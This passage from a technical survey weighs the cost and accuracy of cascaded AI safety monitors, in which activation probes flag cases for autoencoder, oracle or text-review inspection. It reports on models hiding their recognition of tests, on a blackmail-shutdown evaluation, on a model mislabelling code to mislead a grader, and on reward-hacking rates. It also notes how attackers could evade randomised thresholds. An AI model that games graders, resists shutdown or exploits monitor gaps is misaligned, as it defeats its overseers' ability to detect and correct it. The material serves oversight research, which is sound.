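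That paper also notes that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. The answer could be correct, but a text reviewer might have found it just as easily. An inspector can check for this by giving an ordinary language model the same question and the transcript, then comparing the answers.

### The tools in order of cost

Most operators need a trigger for any tool that takes nearly as much compute as running the model, because using it on all traffic would nearly double their computing bill. Only the one-layer autoencoder clearly takes less compute than that. The other tools also suit different stages of an investigation. A feature list or a natural language autoencoder can suggest an explanation when nobody has a theory yet, while an inspector needs a question to use an oracle and a specific suspicion to use patching. An inspector would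 therefore usually begin with a few descriptions or a feature list, and save graphs and patching for cases where the first results include something worth confirming.

The table gives the extra computation for the 1,000-token turn as a multiple of the computation the model used to process that turn. The training figures are the estimates above for the illustrative model, except where the table names another model.

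| Tool and use | Extra computation | Paid for in advance | Needs a trigger? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer | 0.02 | about 460 H100-hours and $130 for labels | No, except for reading the features |
| Activation oracle, one question about one layer | about 1 | 90 H200-hours (70-billion-parameter model) | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders, all 60 layers | 1.3 | about 3,700 H100-hours and $7,700 for labels | Yes |
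| Attribution patching, all layers and tokens | about 3 | nothing | Yes, and a matching prompt |
| Natural language autoencoder, 10 tokens | 5 | at least 576 H100-hours (27-billion-parameter model) | Yes |
| Natural language autoencoder, every token | 500 | the same | Yes |
| Attribution graph, one output token, 1,000 features | up to 1,000, plus 1–2 researcher-hours or about $0.60 for labels | about 19,000 H100-hours with a cross-layer transcoder, no training with neurons | Yes |
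| Exact patching, all layers and tokens | 15,000 to 60,000 | nothing | Yes, and a matching prompt |

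## What detailed inspection adds to reading the transcript

A text reviewer can judge a flagged case with much less compute than most detailed tools need. A reviewer as large as the illustrative model takes about 1,500 forward passes to read a 1,000-token turn and write a 500-token assessment. Generating fifty descriptions with a natural language autoencoder takes 25,000 passes, and the reviewer then needs about 25,000 more to read them. The extra compute is worthwhile only if the descriptions help the reviewer correctly judge cases it would get wrong from a careful reading of the text alone.

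### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

The best evidence for detailed inspection comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves as it would in ordinary use, but models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Developers usually look for this by searching the model's text for remarks about being tested, which misses any recognition the model doesn't mention.

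Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for test recognition in the activations. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and had a natural language autoencoder describe the activation at each one. A language model then checked each description for references to a test or benchmark, and a transcript counted as showing test recognition if any of its 50 descriptions contained one. The language model's verdicts agreed with those of two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

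The audit covered seven evaluations of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and nine of capability. Measured recognition exceeded 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its text. Stated recognition exceeded 5% on only one evaluation, in which the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. In one transcript from that evaluation, the model's reasoning showed no suspicion, but a description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

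The 5% line comes from a control in which the method flagged two of 50 transcripts of coding work inside Anthropic, both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14%, so a result just above 5% isn't clearly different from ordinary work. Errors also add up, as they do when a probe checks every turn, because a transcript counts if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as showing recognition.

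Nobody can observe directly whether a model recognises a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect recognition. Measured recognition was higher on evaluations than in real use. It rose when they pushed the model's activations along a direction associated with testing and fell when they pushed the other way, on all six evaluations where they tried this. When they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, measured recognition fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the drops were small enough to be noise.

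In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that the results would look the same if the activations represented only that a prompt was artificial or formatted like a benchmark. Some descriptions that counted as recognition fit this explanation, such as one that noted a match with the format of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. A model can represent a familiar format without concluding that it is in a test. But the researchers had computed the steering direction by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a matched prompt that didn't, which is more specific than formatting, so the measure probably does track something about tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend it only for comparing evaluations or conditions, because a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time.

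The audit also does not show whether a good text reviewer would have done as well. It compared the descriptions with a search for explicit statements, whereas a text reviewer could estimate from the whole transcript how likely the model was to notice the test. Asking the model afterwards is even simpler. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. The share of evaluations the model identified when testers asked rose from 12.5% to 45.5% between the two versions, while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

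Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer inspecting activations to asking the model a follow-up question. When the model answers, it can draw new conclusions from the full transcript, and it may not answer honestly. But on the blackmail evaluation, a random sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand usually didn't include the place where the model mentioned the test. Even descriptions of the tokens next to such a remark didn't mention a test.

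### Whether a reader could have guessed the cause

In some flagged sessions, the transcript doesn't show the model's motive. In one of the audit's cases, the researchers had rigged a tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. A reader can find the mismatch by comparing the reply with the tool output, but can't tell whether the model was trying to hide it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and then reused its own answer, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

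A later audit examined a case in which Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a variable called No_macro_used with the value True. A reviewer could tell from the code alone that the label was false. The descriptions added a possible motive, to mislead whoever graded the task.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, doubt that such descriptions supply ideas nobody would otherwise have had. They took four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies, including the rigged tool, and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause of each from a description of the behaviour alone. This is a serious objection to using detailed inspection to generate hypotheses, but inspection could still be used to choose between them. A reviewer who can list both a reused answer and a cover-up still has to decide which one happened.

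An auditing benchmark provides better evidence that inspecting activations can reveal more than the transcript does. Researchers had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its responses, and to conceal this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had AI agents investigate the model and try to find the motive behind its odd habits. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that, without access to training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12% of runs, and agents that could only talk to the model or use a sparse autoencoder succeeded in almost none. The result depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model described individual habits but not the motive.

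The gain may not carry over to a monitor. Karvonen and colleagues argue that training a hidden habit into a model puts unusual content into its activations, which stands out because it is absent from the prompt. When a behaviour arises without such training, the cause is usually in the prompt, where a text reviewer can read it too. The agents in the benchmark could also question the model repeatedly, whereas a monitor usually has one finished session to judge.

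### Sparse autoencoders compared with probes

Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record as detectors. Tillman and Mossing recommend feature classifiers, but their comparison was uneven because the plain probes used only the last token, while the feature classifiers used every token. An attention probe can also use every token, so it might have closed part of the gap. On film reviews, where the last token seems to hold most of the signal, the feature classifiers did worse than plain probes when training examples were scarce. They also generalised poorly from English to other languages.

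Two other 2025 studies, one by Kantamneni and colleagues and one by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, were more negative. Tillman and Mossing summarise both as finding that methods based on sparse autoencoders rarely beat the best alternative across many datasets, and that they generalised worse.

The encoder loses some information when it computes its features from the raw activation. A probe trained on the raw activation with enough labelled examples can use everything in it, so the features mainly help when they make it easier to combine tokens or when labels are scarce.

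Inspection and detection are different jobs, so if features detect worse than a probe, that is weak evidence about how well they explain. Suppose a probe for cyberattacks flags a session, and the inspector has to decide whether the user is an intruder or a security tester with permission. There may be no labelled examples of that difference, but a feature list could still include something relevant to it. Features can also make a detector's verdict easier to understand. With plenty of training data, Tillman and Mossing's harassment classifier remained competitive when it used only ten features, few enough for a person to read all their descriptions.

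Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly in direct tests of explanation. In the auditing benchmark, they didn't reliably help the agents with any set of tools. They yielded features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive connecting them. These autoencoders were trained on general data, but earlier agents had succeeded with one trained on the same documents as the model.

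### A second probe to help the reviewer

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, has proposed a way to use activations in the second stage that takes much less compute. A first probe, tuned for low compute and high recall, would filter all traffic. A different probe would then run only on the flagged cases and pass its scores to the language model that reviews the text. For example, it could score each sentence for signs of lying. He would judge the first probe by its recall at a fixed false positive rate, and the second by how much it improves the reviewing model's verdicts.

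If the activations are still available, this second probe adds almost no computation. But the reviewer might trust the scores too much or count the same evidence twice. A session reaches the reviewer because one probe gave it a high score, so another high score from a similar probe adds little evidence. Heimersheim suggests training the reviewer to account for this, or telling it only which sentences scored above the session's average.

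In a first test of the idea, Avi Parrack, whom Heimersheim mentored, led a study that gave a text monitor the scores of deception probes and reported small gains. The study tested whether scores help a reviewer, but not the full arrangement, in which a first probe selects the cases. Tillman and Mossing had a less encouraging result on content moderation, where combining a model's own yes-or-no answer with a probe's score did about as well as the better of the two. Probe scores may add more when the task is detecting deception, because the text itself can mislead the reviewer.

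### How a verbalizer can invent plausible content

A verbalizer is a full language model, so it can fill gaps in an activation with its own knowledge and guesses. It has also learned from Claude's summaries to write detailed descriptions, whether or not the activation contains the details. In one example, a verbalizer wrongly described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Training can reward this error, because a false but related name may still help the reconstructor produce an activation about Korean history. In a monitor, the verbalizer could similarly turn a general theme of computer security into a specific, false accusation.

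Researchers can check a verbalizer's claims about a text against the text itself. The Decoder reports that about 64% of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims about general topics were correct, but only 24% of its claims about specific details such as quotes and numbers were. It is harder to test claims about the model's motives, which are the claims a text reviewer most needs help with.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. As Šekrst and Geld argue, a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which Zhang and Turner trained two natural language autoencoders on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model, starting the first with ordinary descriptions and the second with implausible claims. The first finished with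 a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.70 and the second with 0.68, even though the plausibility of the second's descriptions had risen only from 0.08% to 0.7%. The plausibility of the first's descriptions fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

A description can also reconstruct an activation well by repeating the prompt. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on activations from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Descriptions from an autoencoder with a similar score may therefore add little to the recent text.

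Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried using the reconstructor to check individual claims in a description. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

Changing a description and watching the model's behaviour is a stronger test. When Opus 4.6 reached the end of the first line of a couplet, the descriptions suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when asked for odd ones because its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers.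 Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made it give odd numbers more often.

These experiments show that directions made from the descriptions can affect behaviour, but they don't establish that the model held the belief in the original description. Šekrst and Geld point out that the added direction might act like a new instruction, which would produce the same response.

Question-answering verbalizers raise similar doubts. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a verbalizer may need to train on the same data as the model it inspects. One possible explanation is that it answers from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. Activation oracles also give no measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence,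 using models trained to conceal a secret word. For free-text answers, agreement across twenty samples gave the best estimates. Generating twenty samples takes far more compute than generating one, and an oracle could still repeat the same wrong guess.

Bazzani and Mossing substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text by adding a short final training phase that rewarded accurate statements and penalised false ones, as graded by a language model. When they did the same throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The grading excluded claims about the inspected model's inner state because the grader couldn't check them, so this training directly improves only the claims that a text reviewer can already check.

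In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the reward. Ordinary training compares an activation with a single reconstruction, so two descriptions that lead to the same best guess can earn the same reward, even if one fits a much narrower range of activations. Their version models the whole range of activations that fit a description. On three families of models, it kept the gains in useful information and limited the growth of false claims.

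### Comparisons with a reader of the text

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of a model's activations can reveal information that the model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. For nearly all of 32 wordings of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the text alone. The value of the descriptions therefore depends on the reviewer. An operator with access to a stronger model may do better by giving it the transcript, but a company monitoring its most capable model has no stronger model to use.

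In another test, they gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the sessions in which it invented an answer without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passages included phrases such as "mock license records", while only about 1% of descriptions from honest sessions suggested fabrication. However, a reviewer reading the transcript could also notice that the answer had no source by comparing it with the tool results, and the test doesn't measure how often one would.

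Karvonen and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far. They first collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary conversations and changed the prompts to find their causes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Each experiment produced a claim known to be true or false, such as "renaming the inputs would change this behaviour". The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less.

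Opus 4.8 then judged the claims, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle. None of the tools improved its predictions about Gemma or Qwen3-8B. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't help, nor did an overnight search for better prompts and settings. The tools changed some answers, but the cases where they helped were offset by others where they misled the predictor or left out what mattered. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them. For true claims, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

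The transcript-only predictor matched the tools with less computation, which makes the result stronger. But the cases were mostly ordinary conversations rather than sessions a probe had flagged, and each behaviour had a cause the researchers could find by editing the prompt, which might not reveal a concealed motive. They also excluded activation patching, since changing the activations would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to forecast.

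Their method of finding causes is an alternative to reading activations. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 experiments, cost about $1 to $2 in API calls. At that price, investigating the 1,089 flagged sessions in the earlier example would cost roughly $1,100 to $2,200. Long agent sessions would cost more, and some would be impossible to repeat.

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether tools could detect a state that a model was trained to conceal. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The symbol gave them a label for each conversation. On one set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of responses, rising to 94.3% when the instructions announced an evaluation. The researchers then tried ten linear probes, activation oracles and 22 versions of a method that translates activations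 into likely words. None consistently beat chance at predicting the symbol from earlier activations. However, they had built all the tools on the original model, and the extra training may have changed how the retrained model represents tests. They also didn't try natural language autoencoders, so the experiment doesn't directly contradict the Opus 4.6 audit.

### The experiment that would decide the question

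A decisive experiment would start with sessions a probe had flagged, including false alarms, because those are the sessions the second stage receives. The same language model would judge each session twice, once from the transcript alone and once from the transcript plus activation evidence. No published study appears to have made this comparison with equal compute for both judgments.

For the 1,000-token turn, making and reading fifty descriptions takes about 50,000 forward passes. The text-only reviewer should get the same amount of compute, enough for about 33 separate reviews, longer reasoning or follow-up questions to the monitored model. Reading a 100,000-token session already takes 100,000 passes, so fifty descriptions add only about 50%, but they cover just one token in 2,000. The compute total should also include replaying the session and a share of the tool's training.

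A third condition would help explain any improvement. The reviewer would receive the transcript and fifty descriptions that another language model had written from the text, in the verbalizer's style. If these helped as much as the verbalizer's descriptions, the benefit would come from extra commentary on the transcript rather than from the activations.

The researchers could get labels that don't depend on the transcript or the activations by planting hidden goals, repeating sessions with edited prompts, or training a model to mark its answers, as Donnelly and colleagues did. Each method covers only some kinds of misconduct, so the experiment should use several.

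The researchers would then compare the two reviewers' recall at the same false positive rate. Suppose the flagged sessions include 90 true cases, and the reviewer with only the text catches 72 while the reviewer who also has activation evidence catches 81. If the second reviewer catches 12 cases that the first missed and misses 3 that the first caught, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Ninety true cases are therefore barely enough to detect an improvement of ten percentage points. The researchers should also report results for harmful requests and concealed motives separately. Harmful requests are usually plain in the text, so an average over both groups could hide a real benefit for concealed motives.

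## What the two stages cost and catch together

An operator who knows the cost and accuracy of a second stage can work out what the whole cascade costs and catches, whether that stage reads activations or text. In this section's example, a service handles a million exchanges, 100 of which are true cases. The probe has 95% recall, the inspection has 90%, and each flags 1% of harmless exchanges. Probing an exchange costs 0.001 units and inspecting it costs 10. These numbers are invented, and the probe's recall is optimistic, since McKenzie and colleagues' probe caught only about 43% of true cases at the same false positive rate.

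### Escalation rate, cost and recall

Let π be the base rate. The probe has recall r₁, false positive rate f₁ and cost c₁ per exchange, and the inspection has r₂, f₂ and c₂. The probe escalates a share r₁ of the true cases and a share f₁ of the harmless ones, so the escalation rate is

e = π r₁ + (1 − π) f₁.

In the example, the probe flags a fraction 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01 = 0.010094 of all exchanges. That is 10,094 exchanges, of which 95 are true cases and 9,999 are harmless.

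Every exchange incurs the cost of the probe, but only escalated ones incur the cost of inspection. The average cost per exchange is therefore

C = c₁ + e c₂ = 0.001 + 0.10094 = 0.10194 units,

or about 102,000 units for the million exchanges.

The cascade catches a true case only if both stages flag it. If the two stages make their mistakes independently, the joint recall and joint false positive rate are

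R = r₁ r₂ = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and F = f₁ f₂ = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

| | Cost in units | True cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe alone | 1,000 | 95 | 9,999 |
| Inspecting everything | 10,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 |
| Cascade | 101,940 | 85.5 | 100 |

The cascade catches 4.5 fewer true cases than inspecting everything and uses 9.9 million fewer units, or about 2.2 million fewer units for each additional case missed. It uses about 1,200 units for each case it catches.

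The probe alone catches the most true cases, because the inspection can only remove flags. Inspecting cuts the false alarms from 9,999 to 100 but loses 9.5 true cases. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Their two-stage classifiers sometimes did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. They think this is because a first stage with a low threshold removed many more of the second stage's false positives than of its true detections.

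If one unit is the computation the illustrative 60-layer model uses to process a 1,000-token exchange, ten units are enough for 20 descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, and 0.001 units is enough for several thousand linear probes. Inspecting every exchange in detail would take ten times as much computation as running the model, whereas the cascade adds about 10%. For comparison, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a 23% overhead, together with too many refusals, limited the use of an earlier Anthropic safeguard.

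### Why false positives set the bill

About 99% of the exchanges that the probe escalates in the example are harmless. Doubling the number of true cases would therefore increase total compute by less than 1%, while halving the probe's false positive rate would nearly halve it. With no true cases, the cascade would still use 101,000 units. Harmless exchanges make up most of the escalations until the base rate passes about 1%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues leave true cases out of their compute formula because they assume such cases are a negligible share of real traffic.

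The saving from the cascade is the cost of inspecting everything divided by the cost of the cascade:

S = c₂ / (c₁ + e c₂) = 1 / (c₁/c₂ + e).

This is always less than 1/e, however little compute the probe uses. The limit in the example is 99, and the cascade already reaches 98, so a probe that used no compute would hardly help. Reducing false alarms would help much more. A probe that used ten times as much compute but raised half as many false alarms would cut the total from 102,000 to about 61,000 units.

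A first stage that uses a lot of compute keeps the saving far below the limit. In one of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' systems, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The limit on savings was therefore a factor of 10, but the formula gives only 1 / (0.333 + 0.1) = 2.3. The first stage accounts for 77% of the total compute, which matches the researchers' reported figure. They then replaced it with a linear probe that passed on about 5.5% of production traffic. If the probe's compute is treated as zero, the formula predicts a further reduction by a factor of 7.9, and they report roughly 8. The second stage read text in both systems, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on what it reads. The finished system would have refused only 0.05% of traffic, so fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges would have led to a refusal.

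A first stage that ranks cases poorly saves little at any acceptable recall. *WebOverlay* (2026) measured this in a different field, the detection of overlays on web pages. When its first stage kept 95% of the overlays, it also passed on 89% of the pages, which limits the saving to a factor of 1.13. Passing on only 47% of the pages meant losing 31% of the overlays. The paper recommends running the better detector on every page.

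A steady escalation rate can also be a bad sign. In *StepShield* (2026), fixed text rules check each step an AI agent takes, and a language model judges the steps that the rules can't settle. As the share of rogue behaviour rose from 1% to 20%, the escalation rate rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. *StepShield* correctly treats this as evidence that the savings are robust. But the figures also imply that the rules escalate about 34% of rogue steps and 25% of harmless ones, which is a weak basis for choosing what to inspect. The gap is small partly because the rules settle the most obvious rogue steps themselves.

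### When the behaviour is common

The saving shrinks as the behaviour becomes more common. The table keeps the example's probe and prices and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Escalation rate | Saving |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 98 times |
| 1% | 1.9% | 51 times |
| 11% | 11.3% | 8.8 times |
| 50% | 48.0% | 2.1 times |
| 73% | 69.6% | 1.4 times |
| 96% | 91.2% | 1.1 times |

Rates of reward hacking on agent benchmarks can fall almost anywhere in this table. Goodfire's rates of 50 to 96% belong in the bottom half, as does the 69% that *BenchShield* (2026) reports for 456 agent runs. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which covers mostly older models, reports rates from 0 to 13.9%.

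The rate can also change sharply when a developer releases a new model. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. The audit confirmed reward hacking on 73% of the tasks that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed, but on only 11% for its successor, Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the share fell from 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with GPT-6 Astra. Part of the drop for Fable 5.1 came from tasks it no longer passed, but Fable 5's share was still 67% on the tasks that both Anthropic models passed. A task counted if any successful attempt on it involved cheating, so the share of attempts that involved cheating may be lower. Even so, a cascade that was nearly useless with Fable 5 could become fairly worthwhile for an operator who moved to Fable 5.1.

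When most runs contain the behaviour, an operator can save more by inspecting only part of each flagged run. The agents in *BenchShield* typically did legitimate work before cheating, so much of each run may not need inspection. If 69% of runs are true cases, inspecting only 5% of the tokens in each flagged run raises the saving from a factor of 1.5 to about 30, provided the probe's scores point to the right tokens. An operator who only wants to know how the agents cheat could also inspect a random sample of the flagged runs.

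### Choosing a threshold under a fixed budget

Suppose the operator can afford only half of the 102,000 units. If every inspection costs the same, the best ones to keep are those most likely to find a true case. For an exchange with probe score s, the chance that it is a true case is

P(true | s) = π L(s) / (π L(s) + 1 − π), where L(s) = P(s | true) / P(s | harmless).

The likelihood ratio L(s) is 20 if the score s is 20 times as common among true cases as among harmless ones. Since P(true | s) rises with L(s), the operator should inspect the cases with the highest likelihood ratios first and work down until the money runs out.

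This rule is closely related to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics from 1933. As *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors* (2021) explains, for a given false positive rate, the test with the highest recall flags everything above a fixed likelihood ratio. A budget limits total spending rather than false positives, but a derivation in *Using biochemical circuits to approximately compute log-likelihood ratio for detecting persistent signals* (2019) leads to the same kind of rule for a limit on expected cost. Applied to a monitor, it works as follows. Let λ be the number of detections the operator would give up to save one unit. Inspecting an exchange is worthwhile if r₂ P(true | s) is greater than λ c₂, which rearranges to

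L(s) > λ c₂ (1 − π) / ((r₂ − λ c₂) π).

An operator willing to spend 10,000 units per detection has λ = 0.0001, which gives a cutoff of about 11. A tighter budget raises both λ and the cutoff.

The next table divides the example's exchanges into five bands by probe score. The first three bands contain the 10,094 flagged exchanges.

| Probe score | True cases | Harmless exchanges | Likelihood ratio | Units per true case caught |
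|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest | 60 | 1,000 | 600 | 196 |
| High | 25 | 4,000 | 62 | 1,789 |
| Just above the threshold | 10 | 4,999 | 20 | 5,566 |
| Just below the threshold | 4 | 90,000 | 0.44 | 250,000 |
| Lowest | 1 | 899,901 | 0.011 | 10 million |

Dropping the third band reduces the total to about 52,000 units and loses 9 of the 85.5 detections. Including the fourth band would add 900,000 units and catch 3.6 more true cases.

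Ranking by likelihood ratio gives the same order as ranking by score only if higher scores always have higher ratios. *Remarks on the monotonicity of default probabilities* derives this condition for credit scores. A probe for cyberattacks might violate it by giving its highest scores to professional security testers. The operator should then inspect the second-highest band of scores before the highest.

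Inspecting long sessions also takes more computation. When inspections differ in this way, the operator should rank exchanges by expected detections per unit of computation, r₂ P(true | s) / c₂. For example, ten inspections that use 10 units each and have a 1% chance of success are a better use of computation than one that uses 100 units and has a 5% chance. The generalised lemma reproduced in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) covers such cases.

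In practice, the likelihood ratios are uncertain. An operator with 100 known true cases would estimate the fourth band's ratio from only four of them. The true cases are also a mixture of different kinds of misuse. The lemma guarantees the best test only when both distributions are fully known, so the ranking is best only for the mixture used to estimate it. If attackers change their methods, the best ranking may change too.

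Kramár and colleagues use a related procedure to set their cascade's two thresholds. They start with the language model judging every case, then let the probe make the final decision on more and more cases from the two ends of the score ranking. At each step, they choose the end that adds the least error per language-model call saved. The resulting thresholds depend on how much each kind of error counts. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. They had originally given missed attacks a fifth of their final weight, but raised it because the resulting thresholds missed far too many attacks.

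A budget may also run out partway through a band. With 30,000 units, the operator could inspect the whole top band and a random 46% of the second. Kramár and colleagues show that randomly mixing two thresholds like this can fill the gaps between their operating points, but warn that attackers can exploit the randomness by trying repeatedly. Someone who submitted the same second-band request five times would have a 98% chance of avoiding inspection at least once, a weakness that a fixed cutoff within the band doesn't have.

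### Errors that the two stages share

The cascade's 100 false alarms depend on the assumption that the two stages make independent errors. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical researchers often assume the same about diagnostic tests, partly because it simplifies the mathematics. Without the assumption, each joint rate gains a covariance term, as in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep:

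R = r₁ r₂ + ρ₁ √(r₁(1 − r₁) r₂(1 − r₂))

F = f₁ f₂ + ρ₀ √(f₁(1 − f₁) f₂(1 − f₂)).

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between the two stages' verdicts on true cases, and ρ₀ is the correlation on harmless cases. The table uses the same value for both.

| Correlation | True cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 86.2 | 1,090 | 7% |
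| 0.25 | 87.1 | 2,575 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 88.8 | 5,049 | 2% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two stages' flags on harmless exchanges multiplies the false alarms by 11. Independent stages would both flag only 0.01% of those exchanges, so a little extra overlap is large by comparison. Recall barely changes because both stages already flag nearly all the true cases. The joint recall must be between 85% (r₁ + r₂ − 1) and 90% (the lower of the two recalls).

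The assumption that errors are independent can be far off, as medical data show. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyses data from patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. Among 1,299 people without cancer, the first test was wrongly positive for 129 and the second for 111. If the errors had been independent, about 11 people would have had two false positives, but 63 did, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.48. Two different tests should usually share fewer errors than the same test repeated.

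A probe and a detailed inspection read the same activations, so if legitimate security work produces activations that resemble those of an attack, both may flag it. A text reviewer might share fewer of the probe's mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. However, they measured this on attempted attacks, so it is weak evidence about harmless traffic, where the false alarms come from. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found average agreement of about 0.18 among weak text monitors and 0.58 among competent ones, so improving the monitors may not reduce the overlap.

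An operator can measure the inspection's false positive rate on harmless exchanges that the probe has flagged, instead of estimating the correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, this rate is 11%, compared with 1% on random traffic.

Correlation between the two stages' errors affects recall more when the probe is weaker. With 43% recall at the first stage and 90% at the second, the cascade could catch from 33 to 43 of the 100 true cases, compared with 39 if errors are independent. The low end would occur if the inspection were best at finding the cases the probe misses. This could happen with a probe trained on blatant requests and an inspection that mainly helps with concealed motives.

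### Costs the formula leaves out

*CascadeFilter* (2026), a method for choosing thresholds in a document-filtering cascade, uses a similar formula and describes its result as "a modeled execution cost, not necessarily an observed invoice". For detailed inspection, the largest omission may be the cost of preparing the tools. Dictionaries and verbalizers are trained for one model, so an operator generally has to train new ones when the model changes.

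At the training efficiency assumed in the earlier estimates, the example's 102,000 units come to about 5 H100-hours. Reinforcement learning for one natural language autoencoder took 576 H100-hours on a model smaller than the illustrative one. The table adds those 576 hours to both options.

| Exchanges before the model changes | Cascade, H100-hours | Inspecting everything, H100-hours | Saving |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
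| 1 million | 581 | 1,087 | 1.9 times |
| 100 million | 1,097 | 51,687 | 47 times |
| 1 billion | 5,786 | 511,687 | 88 times |

Only a large service has enough traffic to make training a small share of its total compute. Running the cascade would take more GPU time than estimated, because writing descriptions uses GPUs less efficiently. Training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 19,000 H100-hours, as much as running the cascade on 3.6 billion exchanges.

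The probe also needs retraining for each model. This usually takes little computation, but including long texts in the training data made it take 22 times as much for Kramár and colleagues. For probes that read one layer, they recommend storing the training activations on disk so that new designs are faster to try. For probes that read every layer, the storage grows with the number of layers, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues recommend recomputing the activations instead.

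Recovering activations for inspection can take more compute than the inspection itself. Replaying a 1,000-token exchange takes one unit of compute, which adds about 10% to the example's total. But if each flagged exchange comes at the end of a 100,000-token session, the model has to reprocess the whole session, which takes 100 units. The total then rises to about 1.1 million units, and the reduction in compute falls from 98-fold to 9-fold. Keeping the activations in a buffer avoids the replay but takes up to 96 GB for each active session. The operator also has to spend compute inspecting some unflagged exchanges to estimate what the probe misses.

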